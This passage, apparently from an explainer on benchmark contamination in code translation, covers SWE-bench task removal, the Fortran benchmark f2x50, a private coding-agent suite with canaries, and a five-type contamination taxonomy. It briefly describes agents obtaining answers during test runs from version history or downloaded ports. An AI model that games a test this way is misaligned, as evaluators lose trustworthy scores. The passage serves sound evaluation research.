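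Wu and colleagues then removed the flagged items from two widely used bug-fixing benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench. On tasks of medium difficulty, the success rates of the ten best entries fell by more than 20% of their original value. The effect shrank from 40% for entries from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025.

Wu and colleagues take the smaller effect as a sign that newer models are better at solving tasks they have not seen. This fits the formula for inflation given earlier, p × (A_seen − A_0), because exposure can add less as a model's accuracy without exposure (A_0) rises. But the drops don't measure inflation directly, because the remaining tasks may be harder than those removed, and there may be few of them. The Stack v2 contains 78.9% of the patches in SWE-bench Verified, so removing those tasks would leave only about 105 of the 500, divided among several levels of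 difficulty.

Evaluators could apply the second stage to translation by checking whether both versions of a function were public before the cutoff. This would remove nearly all of the CodeXGLUE set, because its Java and C# methods have been available as pairs since 2021. Evaluators would need a new test set for current models.

### Code with no public translation

Training on both versions of a program together seems to raise a model's translation score much more than training on only the input. Evaluators can therefore use old, public programs if nobody has published a translation of them. *f2x50* bases one of its selection rules on this idea.

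For *f2x50*, Surana and Srinivasan (2026) selected 50 public projects written in Fortran, a language still common in scientific software. They excluded any project with a known public translation into Python, so that a model could not score well by looking up the answer. The projects contain about 6.6 million lines and range from the linear algebra library LAPACK to the chemistry program CP2K.

The rule applies only to Python, although the benchmark is meant for translation into any language. LAPACK, for example, has long had a public C version called CLAPACK. Anyone using f2x50 to test translation into C would have to search for existing C translations. Anyone testing newer models on translation into Python would also have to repeat the original search, because someone may have translated one of the projects since.

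A model may also have been trained on another program that does the same job. One of the projects, `roots-fortran`, finds the points where a function equals zero. Python's SciPy library implements several of the methods it uses, including bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval. SciPy's versions are not translations of the project, but a model that has memorized them may be able to complete the task with little information from the Fortran code.

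BLEU can't be used without an existing translation as a reference, so f2x50 instead has 561 checks that compare the translation's results with expected behaviour on fixed inputs. Of these, 446 run code from the original Fortran files, but they cover only 131 different routines. A translation could pass every check and still contain serious errors in the millions of lines that the checks never run.

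Surana and Srinivasan also warn against using the benchmark to improve a translation system and then reporting the result as performance on unseen code. This applies even if the model's weights never change, because a team that adjusts its prompts or repair rules until more of the f2x50 checks pass has fitted the system to the test. They advise such teams to disclose this and to set aside separate projects for development before looking at them.

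### Keeping the tests private

Evaluators who never publish their test programs avoid most of the ways copies get into training data. I have found no large private benchmark for code translation, but Arjmandi built one for coding agents, which are models that use software to edit files and run commands.

Of the suite's 256 tasks, 179 come from four private codebases belonging to Arjmandi's employer, and the other 77 are contest problems published after 2 March 2026.

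The agents worked on copies of the code that contained neither the hidden tests nor the reference patches. Arjmandi also put unique strings, called canaries, into the private material, so that a model reproducing them would reveal a leak. Arjmandi did not check whether the models in the study could reproduce the canaries, and so claims only that the stated cutoffs and the private origin of the code rule out documented exposure, not exposure by an unknown route.

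Running a private test suite on a company's systems also exposes the suite to that company. In a first round, models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted all 256 tasks, so both companies' systems received the task descriptions and the code. As Matton and colleagues pointed out, a company may train its next model on a sample of the requests it receives. A private suite is therefore safest the first time an evaluator uses it, unless the company has agreed not to train on the data.

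Outsiders cannot inspect private tasks for faults. About 30 of the repository tasks require solutions to match internal names exactly, which lowers scores for reasons unrelated to ability. Arjmandi did not record which tasks these are, so nobody can recalculate the results without them. The suite is also small and narrow. The main experiment used 80 tasks, which gives most scores a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and all the repository tasks come from one company.

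That narrowness can be an advantage for a company planning a translation project. If the company has already ported part of a private system by hand, it can hold back some of the finished functions as a test. The result is weak evidence of how a model would perform on other companies' code, but the test uses the kind of code the company wants to translate.

### What each remedy leaves open

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedies fail to stop it. Besides the direct, derivative and distributional types described earlier, they include a temporal and an acquired type. The last column of the table shows how all five apply to code translation.

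| Type | What reaches the model | Main remedy | Possible case in translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The test item, in any form | Keep the test private or delete copies | A TransCoder function and its translation on GitHub |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | Check where the material came from | A private test adapted from GeeksforGeeks solutions |
| Temporal | An outcome that became known later | Use items still unresolved at the cutoff | A Python port of an f2x50 project, published after the benchmark |
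| Distributional | Many examples of the same pattern | Vary the items or generate new ones | A new contest problem with a textbook solution |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | Isolate the test and review the logs | An agent that downloads an existing C# port |

Each type of overlap can remain after evaluators apply the remedy for the type listed above it. To check for distributional overlap, Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to alter the test items without changing the skill they test, then reporting scores on both the original and altered items. A difference between the scores is evidence, but not proof, that the model relies on a familiar pattern.

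Acquired contamination occurs when an agent finds the answer during a test run rather than in its training data. The answer may be in a project's version history or on the web, even if the benchmark is newer than the model. Cutting off web access doesn't stop the agent from reading the version history. Because exposure depends on what the agent does in each run, the benchmark's developers cannot guarantee that a score is clean, and the evaluator has to examine the run's logs.

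Angulo and colleagues therefore propose a short form to accompany each published score. It records which groups of items the evaluator tested, how hard the evaluator tried to get the model's best performance, which contamination controls were in place, and whether the items have been replaced. Evaluators may answer "unknown".

Two people from outside the team examined 41 documents, 21 from seven organisations and 20 evaluation papers, to see what developers and researchers already disclose. None addressed all five types of contamination, and only 13% stated how much effort had gone into getting the best performance from the model. The percentages are rough because the two readers often disagreed about how to classify a document. Their median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a commercial model with secret training data is tested on public functions such as TransCoder's,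 the accurate entry for direct contamination will often be "unknown".
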